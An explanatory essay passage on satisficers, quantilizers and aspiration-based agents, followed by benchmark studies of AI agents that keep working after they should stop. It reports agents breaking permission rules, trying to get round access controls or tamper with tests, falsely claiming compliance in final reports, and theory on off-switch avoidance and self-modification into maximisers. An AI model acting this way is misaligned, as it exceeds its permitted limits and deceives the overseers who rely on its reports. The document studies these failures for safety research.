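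With a threshold of 0.95, Mickey's broom can fill the cauldron to the brim and stop, however cheap another check would be.

### Which acceptable action?

The threshold doesn't determine which acceptable action the broom takes. If the broom takes the first one it finds, the outcome depends on the order of its search, which nobody designed to prevent floods. The broom stops at a full cauldron only because filling to the brim comes before endless pouring on its list. If endless pouring came first, the broom would flood the workshop, because that action's score of 0.999 also passes the threshold.

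Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the low-impact proposal, considers this the real problem with satisficers. The rule doesn't require a satisficer to do the minimum necessary, though people imagine that it will. The broom could dam the river, enchant a thousand more brooms and then fill the cauldron, and this plan would be just as acceptable under the rule as filling the cauldron alone. A designer who wants the least disruptive acceptable plan has to add that requirement, which means she has to measure disruption.

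A threshold on the expected score can also let through wild gambles. In the discussion below Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a reader considers a satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected output of at least nine paperclips. A plan with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected output of ten, so it passes, though it will almost certainly make none. Mickey's broom can't accept such a gamble because its score never exceeds 1, so an expected score of 0.95 requires a 95% chance of a full cauldron. For a goal without an upper limit, the designer needs both a cap on the score and a threshold somewhat below the cap.

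### Turning into a maximiser

Armstrong's original objection was that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn into a maximiser. Unless other agents penalise maximisers, a maximiser of U achieves at least as high an expected score as a satisficer in the same position:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

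So if the satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its threshold, it may be easier to become a maximiser, or build one, and let the maximiser do the planning.

Armstrong added another reader's example to the post. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because it meets her threshold. Her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so before the toss Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

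She wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, such as "refuse the nine". Armstrong accepts this, but points out that she would then behave as a maximiser anyway. That is true in this game because her threshold is the highest expected total anyone can get. If her threshold were only 8.5, she would not need to change.

The title of Armstrong's post therefore slightly overstates the case. If anything can pass a satisficer's threshold, maximising will pass it too, so the satisficer has no particular reason to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one.

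### Keeping the expected score within a range

An upper limit would give the agent a reason not to maximise. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which aims for an expected score between two numbers. It won't generally turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser might exceed the upper limit.

Such an agent can behave in ways that no ordinary score would produce. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and take one of them as its score. One possible policy is to take the larger number if both are above ½, and otherwise to choose at random. Armstrong gives the expected score as 19/48, but this seems to be a slip. Both numbers are above ½ a quarter of the time, and the larger one then averages 5/6, so the total is

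$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{25}{48}$$

His point still holds after the correction. An agent with a narrow target around 25/48 could adopt this policy, though maximising no natural score would lead to it.

*Agents that don't become maximisers*, another of his posts from 2017, describes a stranger case, in which an agent wants an expected score between 4 and 6. Three actions set the score to 0, 5 and 10, but one is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. It can meet its target by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. A maximiser can't choose in a circle like this, because it has to rank the actions. Any strict ranking would also miss the target, since changing the choices to fit one moves the average by at least 5/3.

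Armstrong doesn't claim that these agents are useful or safe. A target range for the expected score allows an agent to mix an extreme plan with a useless one. If Mickey asked for an expected score between 0.45 and 0.55, the broom could toss a coin to decide whether to pour without end or do nothing.

The agent may also prefer not to know things. Suppose the range is 0.90 to 0.95 and the broom puts the chance of a full cauldron at 0.92. If it looked and found the cauldron full, its expected score would rise to 1, above the range, and it would have a reason to tip some water out, so it might do better by its own standard if it never looked. A commenter on the second post calls the design highly unstable and expects such an agent to rewrite itself into something else very quickly.

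### Aspiration-based agents

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) turn the idea of a target range into a planning algorithm. They call the target an *aspiration*. The user names one or more quantities and specifies which expected totals are acceptable, and the agent must act so that the expected totals fall within that set. Co-author Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a wider project on such agents.

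The method is fairly simple when there is one quantity and one target value. For each action in each situation, the algorithm first computes the lowest and highest totals the agent could expect after taking it. It then identifies the actions that keep the target achievable.

Suppose Mickey wants an expected ten litres of water and the broom has time for two trips. On each trip it can stay at home, fetch a six-litre pail, or fetch a twelve-litre tub. It drops the tub a quarter of the time, so a tub brings nine litres on average. These numbers are invented. On the second trip, the broom can expect anything from 0 to 9 litres. The table adds this range to the expected amount from each action on the first trip.

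| First trip | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 9 |
| Fetch the pail | 6 | 15 |
| Fetch the tub | 9 | 18 |

A maximiser would take the tub twice. The aspiration-based broom can take either the pail or the tub first, but it can't stay at home, because it could then no longer reach ten litres.

If the broom takes the pail first, the algorithm sets the target for the last trip by proportion. Ten litres is four ninths of the way from 6 to 15, so the new target is four ninths of the way from 0 to 9, which is four litres. No single action brings an expected four litres, so the broom takes the pail again with probability 2/3 and stays at home with probability 1/3. It ends up with either twelve litres or six, an average of ten.

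If the broom takes the tub first, ten is one ninth of the way from 9 to 18, and the new target is one more litre, whether or not the broom drops the tub. After a spill, it therefore leaves the cauldron almost empty. The average is still right, because ¾ × 13 + ¼ × 1 = 10, but Mickey might have hoped the broom would try to make up the loss. The general scheme would also allow a target of four litres after a spill and none after a success, which averages ten too.

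Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will be acceptable if the target is feasible at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers finite environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. Unlike Armstrong's agent, this one can learn from what it observes and still meet its target, because the algorithm has a new feasible target ready for each possible observation. The guarantee covers only the expected totals, so a single run can end far from them.

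Mickey could set a separate threshold for each of several quantities, such as at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 0.1% chance of a flood. A plan that met both thresholds would gain nothing from more pails or checks. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, so it can't accept a higher chance of a flood in exchange for a fuller cauldron. But Mickey still has to think of floods, and the rule doesn't limit anything he leaves out.

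Many plans usually meet the target, and Dima and colleagues want the agent to choose safer ones. They suggest staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. They also suggest a measure called *disordering potential*, which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given situation, whether deliberately or through a fault. An agent that avoids situations with a high disordering potential would tend not to take control of a dam, for example. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since that would be another kind of extreme optimisation. They suggest that the agent instead choose at random, with higher probabilities for actions that do well on these measures.

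The paper proposes these criteria but does not test whether they make an agent safer. Its numerical experiments measure how much computation the method needs in small random environments.

### Quantilizers

Dima and colleagues also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is true only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. A *quantilizer* builds that condition into the selection rule by drawing actions from a distribution that people already trust.

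Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer when she was a research fellow at MIRI. Its designer supplies a *base distribution* D, for example the actions that people would take in the same position, each with its probability, and a fraction q. The program sorts the actions by expected score. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined base probability reaches q, and then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities:

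$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ scores above the cut-off} \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ scores below it} \end{cases}$$

A program could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 actions from D, keeping the ten that score highest and choosing one of them at random. If q is 1, the quantilizer just samples from D. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under D.

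Suppose Mickey takes his base distribution from a thousand sorcerers' apprentices, of whom 100 do nothing, 400 pour one pail, 350 fill the cauldron to the brim, 149 fill it and check once, and one never stops pouring. The scores in the last column of the table include a ten-point deduction for a flood, as in Mickey's fuller list of wishes.

| q | What the broom might do | Chance of endless pouring | Expected score | Expected value to Mickey |
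|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of the five actions | 0.1% | 0.736 | 0.726 |
| 0.5 | Fill, fill and check, or pour without end | 0.2% | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| 0.1 | Fill and check, or pour without end | 1% | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| 0.01 | Fill and check, or pour without end | 10% | 0.995 | −0.005 |
| 0.001 | Pour without end | 100% | 0.999 | −9.001 |

With q at 0.5, the broom does much better than the average apprentice and rarely floods the workshop. Lowering q further barely improves the score, but each tenfold cut makes a flood ten times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that if a designer tunes a quantilizer for performance, it will appear to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

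### The bound on harm

The attraction of a quantilizer is that its designer can limit the harm without knowing which actions are harmful. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the scoring rule overlooks in action *a*, and suppose it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

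A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times as much expected harm as the people whose actions it samples from. If they would take some disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in ten thousand.

No rule can guarantee less expected harm than a quantilizer for the same expected score. If a rule makes an action *r* times as likely as it is under D, expected harm could be *r* times as great, because the designer can't rule out that this action is the only harmful one. To keep that factor at 1/q or below, the rule can give each action a probability of at most D(*a*)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability, in descending order of score, until the total reaches 1. By the same reasoning, expected harm has no bound if a maximiser takes an action that has zero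 probability under D.

MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose the broom quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.01, and a disaster takes three steps. If one person in a hundred would take each step on reaching it, the whole sequence has a base probability of one in a million. If each step also scores highest, the quantilizer takes it every time, and the disaster is certain. The bound allows the base probability to be multiplied by 100³, or a million, over three steps, so it no longer limits the probability of this disaster.

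Quantilizing whole plans fixes this. The factor is then 100 however many steps a plan has, and the disaster has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. But the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. The designer also needs a base distribution over complete plans, and the agent has to follow its plan without choosing again partway through.

The bound doesn't help either when ordinary actions already carry a large expected harm, because it allows up to 100 times that harm. MIRI mentions that quantilizers can also go wrong when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This might be true of any actions with large and unpredictable long-term effects.

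Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers scoring rules that can overlook benefits as well as harms. If the rule can miss large harms but only limited benefits, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If it can miss large benefits but only limited harms, the best guarantee comes from either maximising, which can lose no more than the limit on missed harms, or imitating people. If it can miss both without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

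To see why, suppose that doing nothing has a huge hidden benefit, that filling and checking has a huge hidden cost, and that the two cancel out across the thousand apprentices. With q = 0.1, the broom nearly always fills and checks and never chooses to do nothing, so it incurs more of the cost than the apprentices do on average and gets none of the benefit.

### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, giving each agent a score that only partly matched what the designer wanted. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring fraction q of recorded human games, with q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximised the score.

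| Game | Score given to the agents | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned over and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want | Somewhat worse |

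The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games, even where they had no guarantee of doing so. Carey also claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Its failure to do so in Video Pinball, the one game where the guarantee applies, is disappointing for the theory.

The small number of recordings may be part of the problem. Carey had 3,835 for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, so with q = 0.01 the pinball network was trained on about four games. A network trained on a few samples also only approximates a quantilizer, and the theorem doesn't cover approximations. The experiments are good evidence that copying people's better attempts avoids the worst exploits, but weak evidence that it works better than copying all their attempts.

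Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study a different version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent explores an environment where the observed reward is false in some situations. It then picks at random among the situations whose observed reward is at least δ, goes to the one it picked and stays there.

Suppose 20 situations have a true reward above 0.9, and a broken sensor reports a reward of 1 for a worthless situation. A maximiser chooses the worthless situation. The quantilizing agent chooses it only one time in 21 with δ set to 0.9, but might choose it every time with δ set to 0.99. The designer has to set δ in advance, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent could adjust it from experience. Exploring first is also reasonable only where the agent can recover from whatever it tries.

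Quantilizing can help against a faulty predictor as well as a faulty score. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same rule in 2017, for planning with a learned model of the world. There, the highest-scoring plan may be one whose outcome the model mispredicts, as Zhang and colleagues believe happened in the Wall task.

### A maximiser with a few bits

One objection is that a quantilizer is only a weak maximiser. Choosing from the top 1% of a distribution takes about 6.6 bits of selection, because 2^6.6 is roughly 100. If the base distribution covers all computer programs and favours short ones, a quantilizer with q = 2^−*n* does about as well as a maximiser whose plan has to fit into *n* bits, give or take a constant.

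A plan that takes *n* bits to write down has a base probability of around 2^−*n*, so the best such plan is enough to fill the quantilizer's top fraction, unless better plans fill it first. Conversely, the maximiser could use its *n* bits to pick from a fixed pseudo-random list of 2^*n* programs, at least one of which is probably in the top 2^−*n*. The critic concludes that if restricting a powerful maximiser's output to a few bits isn't a satisfactory way to make it safe, then neither is quantilizing.

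The equivalence depends on using random short programs as the base distribution, which nobody should trust. A ruthless optimiser may be quite a short program, so a random short program has a real chance of being one. With human actions as the base, a quantilizer with q = ¼ is more like a person whose choices somebody else can influence by two bits, which is not very alarming. The objection does show that a small q is little evidence of safety without a good base distribution.

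It isn't clear where a good base distribution would come from, as *Embedded Agency* points out. Recordings of people don't show what they would do in new situations, and a model trained on them may give too much probability to actions that no person would take. If the model puts the chance of a disastrous action at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it one time in ten.

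### Seeking power without maximising

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli argue that seeking power doesn't depend on maximising. They consider any selection rule that would choose differently if the same scores were assigned to different outcomes. If most outcomes require the agent to keep its options open, then most ways of assigning the scores lead it to do so. The result covers satisficers and quantilizers as well as maximisers.

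In a small example, stopping short of the maximum makes very little difference to whether an agent avoids being switched off. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, in one of which somebody switches the agent off at the start, and ten different scores can be assigned to the outcomes in any order. A maximiser avoids the off-switch in 90% of the arrangements. A quantilizer that gives every outcome the same base probability, with q = 0.2, picks one of the top two at random. It always avoids the off-switch in 80% of the arrangements, and has an even chance of accepting it in the other 20%.

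The theorem's quantilizer has a uniform base distribution, and so does the one in a matching proposition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Picking an outcome at random from this list would leave the agent running 90% of the time. The bound on harm still holds, but it is useless because 0.9 divided by 0.2 is more than 1. If the base distribution came from people who very rarely disable off-switches, a quantilizer would rarely do so either. The result is a strong argument against relying only on a threshold, as satisficers do, or only on a fraction. It is a much weaker argument against a quantilizer with a well-chosen base distribution.

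### Keeping the rule in successors

A realistic maximiser protects its scoring rule, but *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no comparable reason to keep its selection rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. A successor that maximised the same score would score higher.

MIRI replies that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people very rarely hand a decision to a powerful maximiser, doing so has a low base probability. A quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q, while a satisficer has no such limit.

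The reply works for filling cauldrons, which people do by hand. It works less well for programming or scheduling, where people routinely use optimisation software. A quantilizer that imitated them would do the same, and if better software led to higher scores, it would tend to choose the most powerful software in its base distribution. The protection also only limits the probability of building a maximiser. A quantilizer that makes many separate decisions has many chances to build one, and a single maximiser may be enough to cause harm.

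### The cost in performance

These rules reduce a system's performance even when its score is right, and Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that the reduction is too large. A company that adopts such a rule may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

How much performance the rule loses depends on what it is compared with. In Carey's games, the maximiser scored highly but produced poor results, so limiting it lost nothing the designer wanted. In the apprentices' example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets within 0.01 of the highest possible score. The loss can be small where people already do a task fairly well and a modest improvement is enough.

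It is much larger for tasks that people can hardly do. Suppose one human research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some disease. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find such a plan at most one time in ten million. For it to find one reliably, the designer would have to set q to about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow an equally rare catastrophe to become certain.

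## Testing whether an agent stops when it should

A designer who writes the selection rule can choose one that stops early, but many AI agents have no such rule to edit. They are trained policies, language models that work through a task by calling tools such as a command line or a payment system. To find out whether one stops when it should, she has to give it a job it can't properly finish and watch what it does.

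*Over-persistence* means continuing to work after the evidence available to the agent shows that it is unable or not permitted to finish. Inability and lack of permission need different tests. An agent with no write access to its files can't finish without help, while an agent that needs a second signature on a payment may be able to send the money without one but isn't permitted to.

### How to build the test

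Final results alone are a poor guide, because an agent that gives up at the first error and one that works until its budget runs out both fail the task. A test that used only impossible tasks would also give full marks to an agent that never tried anything. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, deal with both problems in a benchmark called ImpasseBench. Their procedure has four steps:

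1. Take a task that the agent could normally finish, and block it.
2. Write down in advance what the agent would have to see to know that it is stuck.
3. Run the agent, find the first step at which it has seen all of this, and count what it does afterwards.
4. Run the agent on the same task with no fault, and again with a fault that clears if it retries. Giving up on either of these counts as a failure.

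Chen and colleagues started with 102 software-repair tasks, allowed 80 steps for each run, and used twelve blockers. Six of the blockers, such as a read-only disk, require outside help. Three let the agent write a repair but not test it, so it should save its work and report that the repair is untested. Two clear after one or two failed attempts. In the last, the bug doesn't exist, and the agent should check this and report it.

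For each blocker, the researchers wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that lists the necessary evidence. If the agent can't write to a source file, for example, the evidence is complete once it has been refused and has also either seen that the administrator owns the file or tried to change the permissions and failed. The refusal alone is not enough because the agent might be able to change the permissions. When the connection to the workspace drops, the card requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault produces the same error twice and then clears.

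If the budget is *B* steps, the evidence is complete at step *t*\*, and the agent makes *N* tool calls after that, the share of the remaining budget it spends on them is

$$S = \frac{N}{B - t^*}$$

In one run with a missing software package, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence at step 3 but made 77 more calls, so *S* was 77/(80 − 3) = 1. It used those calls to edit the source and try to replace the package. The researchers detected nothing unsafe in the run.

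Some of that work may have been reasonable. Chen and colleagues say that complete evidence doesn't prove a repair is impossible. In their second experiment, on other tasks, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B never handed over a task with a missing package, yet it solved at least 46 out of 100. It could apparently write a correct repair without being able to run it. Missing packages account for only 6% of the runs that supposedly needed outside help in the main experiment, so they can't change the totals much. But anyone building such a test should check that the blocked tasks can't be finished.

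### Agents that have the evidence and carry on

Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs from eight model configurations. When the agent needed outside help but had no special hand-over tool, it reached sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. The agents still used up the whole budget in 33.5% of runs. They made about 39 more tool calls after the evidence was complete, and only one run in five ended within ten steps of having it.

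The budget wasn't unusually tight or generous for the work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one ended within it. The averages conceal very large differences between models:

| Model | Unblocked tasks repaired | Blocked runs that used up the budget | The same, with a hand-over tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% |
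| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0% |

Knowing when to stop doesn't follow from skill at repairing software. The two GPT-5.6 models, which repaired the most tasks, never ran out of steps, and the two Qwen models, which repaired the fewest, almost never did. In the solvable controls, Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired 42.2% of tasks with a temporary fault, nearly the same as with no fault, which suggests that the Qwen models don't simply give up easily.

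When the bug was already gone, agents correctly reported this and changed nothing in only about 11% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its budget in 54.9% of these runs, more often than when it was locked out of something. It may be harder for an agent to conclude that there is nothing to do than that it can't do something, but the agents were also wrongly told that there was a bug.

In 3.8% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent tried to get round access controls or interfere with the tests. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 18%. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had seen enough evidence to justify asking for help. This is partly because the evidence was usually complete within the first tenth of the budget, and an agent has little reason to look for a way round a barrier before it has met one.

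### Handing over to a person

The agents could have stopped honestly in all these runs by ending the task and marking their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues then repeated each run with an added tool that ends the run and sends a person a report of the problem, the evidence and the help needed. They told the agent to use this tool for lasting problems that it couldn't solve itself.

Among pairs of runs that both reached sufficient evidence, the share that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. (The first figure differs from 33.5% because it excludes pairs in which either run lacked the evidence.) The average number of tool calls made after finding the evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents still found the evidence at about step 7.5, so the change affected what they did afterward. The effects of the tool and the instruction can't be separated, because the researchers always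 added them together.

Attempts to get round restrictions after the evidence also fell, from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. Chen and colleagues point out that agents that stop sooner have less time to make such attempts, so the drop doesn't show that they became more careful at each step.

The temporary faults test whether the tool makes agents give up too readily. In ten of 816 runs with a workspace fault that clears after two failures, the agent handed the task over without writing a repair. GPT-5.6 Terra made nine of these mistakes, all in the 15 runs where its file editor failed first, and none in the 87 runs where the command line failed first. Across all models, the share of unblocked tasks repaired barely changed, going from 60.8% to 61.3%. On this evidence, the tool prevents far more wasted work than it causes.

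The option to hand over helps only agents that use it. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed over in 19.7% of the runs that needed help and usually declared its work finished but unverified instead. For this model, Chen and colleagues wrote a monitor that detects the telltale combination of errors. The monitor then reminds the agent of what it has seen, prompts it to consider what work is still possible, and provides a partly completed report. After a hand-over, a script removed the blocker and the agent could continue.

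On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised hand-overs from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without a fault, the success rate was about 50% with or without the monitor. Stopping made more repairs possible here because a person or a script responded to the hand-overs. The same hand-overs would achieve much less in a workplace where nobody reads the reports.

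GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, judged that 74.1% of the reports gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all described the problem and the help needed, but 35.7% were incomplete about what the agent had already done or checked. Terra's own reports had the highest pass rate, at 92.1%. The reports were judged without identifying which model had written them, but a check by human engineers would be more convincing.

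### When the agent may not finish

Chen and colleagues mostly test whether an agent recognises what it cannot do. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) test what an agent does when it can finish a task only by breaking a rule. Citing OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, they write that agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks and increasingly acted outside their permitted limits on tasks they couldn't solve.

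The benchmark has 97 scenarios in seven invented organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. In a typical scenario, a user asks the agent to send a batch of payments and then leaves. One payment needs two signatures and has only one. The agent can make the other payments and report that one still needs a signature, or it can break the rule and complete the batch. Nobody who could approve the payment is available, so waiting doesn't help.

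Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and the agent has to use its tools to check which items the rule covers. In the second, the user states the same rule in the instruction. In the third, there is no rule and the action is permitted, so an agent that holds back is being too cautious.

Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models, which anyone can download, with and without *persistence*, a set of instructions and reminders to keep going. The system prompt includes an instruction to work until the task is complete, and the user's message ends with a similar sentence. Whenever the agent stops early, the software sends a reminder to continue, up to six times. Each reminder begins with a notice that it doesn't come from the user, so that the agent won't mistake it for permission. Code then checks whether the agent changed the item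 that the rule protects.

| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

With persistence, the violation rate for documented rules again varied widely between models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The third version of each task, which has no rule, helps distinguish obeying a rule from failing to act. GLM 5.3 took the permitted action in 94.3% of these tasks, the highest rate of any model, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing. But gpt-oss-20b took it in only 63.9%, and some of its apparent obedience was failure to do the work.

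Ignorance of the rule explains very few of the violations. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A language model also read a sample of the transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations it found that the agent had written the rule down before acting.

The repeated reminders weren't the whole cause either. Lee and colleagues looked at the 439 pairs of runs in which the agent broke the rule only with persistence. In half of them, the agent broke it before any reminder arrived, when it had seen only the opening instructions.

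In about a third of the 178 violations that the language model judged, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied, so an operator who relied on that report would have missed the violation.

### Quiet users and questioning users

Persistence also makes agents more useful, which is why people ask for it. A companion study, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), gave three open models a set of hard optimisation problems that do have solutions. Persistence raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%, while the number of tool calls went up two and a half times. Almost all the improvement in quality came by the fourth reminder.

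On tasks that the agent couldn't finish within the rules, the same prompts raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. There were only three such tasks: shrinking a record store without deleting records under a legal hold, releasing software when an approval was missing, and sending a partner a customer list that left out customers protected by a privacy policy. The runs "without persistence" also put pressure on the agent, because the standard software already included an instruction to keep working until the task was done.

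Lee and colleagues then added four versions of a simulated user, each of which replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The silent user sent only a note that there was no response. The assenting user said to continue, the delegating user said "I trust you", and the questioning user asked the agent to justify its last action before going on. All four conditions included the persistence prompts.

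| Condition | Violations, three open models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

With the questioning user, violations fell almost to their level without the extra prompts, and the agent did no worse on the optimisation problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from quiet oversight and that only a questioning user removes it.

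That conclusion is too strong, given the results with the silent user. Messages with no content lowered the rate for the open models from 68.8% to 47.2%, and the questions lowered it only another 5.5 points. The runs with a user also paused for sign-off before the agent's first change to a file or database, although this didn't block violations. Regular interruptions may therefore account for most of the benefit. The comparison with the delegating user gives much stronger evidence, at least for the open models, where an expression of trust seems to have undone nearly all the benefit of the interruptions.

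A written instruction could partly replace a user who questions the agent. With no user present, telling the agent to keep notes on what it was doing and the basis for each decision reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4% on three of the four models. A questioning user reduced them to 25.0% on the same models. The notes made no difference for gpt-oss-20b, although it wrote them in all 48 runs.

### What users report

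These benchmarks use tasks designed to have no proper ending, so their percentages don't measure how often agents keep going too long in everyday work. To study what people complain about, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect.

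Endless or idle running was the largest of the 23 categories, with 15.4% of the reports, more than three times the 4.5% for stopping too early. Asking for permission unnecessarily accounted for 1.2%.

These are shares of complaints, not failure rates. People may be more likely to post about an agent that runs all night and spends its owner's money than about one that stops early. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it. Of the 17 participants who considered endless running, 11 had experienced it. This suggests the problem is familiar, but the sample is tiny.

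One Reddit user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A test that counted steps would show the agent persisting far too long, but a strong desire to finish seems an unlikely cause.

### Why do agents carry on?

Agents that continue when they should stop may have learned a general drive to finish during training. They may also be obeying an instruction to continue, or misjudging what is still possible or permitted. Each cause would need a different fix, and the experiments only partly separate them.

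Obedience is the easiest cause to test, because an experimenter can remove the instruction. Lee and colleagues ran a version of Unfinished-Bench in which an agent that stopped received only a notice that the message wasn't from the user, with no request to keep going. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, violations didn't differ significantly from those without persistence, so the words "keep going" seem to matter more than the extra turn. But agents broke 32.2% of documented rules without those words, about three quarters of the rate with them, so obedience to the added instructions can't be the main cause.

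Agents might still be obeying the original request too literally. In 83% of the judged violations, they gave the user's goal as a reason. They also broke far fewer rules when the user stated them, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that agents give more weight to instructions than to documents. That is plausible, but the user's version also named the items the rule covered. In the other version, the agent had to identify those items by combining the document with what its tools showed. The lower rate could therefore reflect better obedience to the user, an easier problem, or both.

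Other evidence points more directly to poor judgement. In 37 of the 178 judged violations, the agent broke the rule as a test or by mistake. In 30%, it claimed an exception applied, when by design none did. The monitor in Chen and colleagues' experiment gave Qwen3-Coder 30B no new facts about the blocker, yet hand-overs more than doubled, so the model had probably failed to put together the facts it already had. But the monitor's reminder also suggested reconsidering and supplied a half-written report, and either might have helped an agent that already knew it was stuck.

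Likewise, the 98.6% figure means that the evidence appeared in the agent's tool results, whether or not the agent drew the right conclusion from it.

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards finishing tasks. The table of models gives this some support, because models from the same family behaved alike even when they differed in skill. But none of these experiments changed the training, and model families differ in many other ways. A proper test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one only for finishing tasks and the other also for stopping at the right time, and run both on the same blocked and solvable tasks. Lee and colleagues do not claim that persistence from a prompt is the same as persistence from training.

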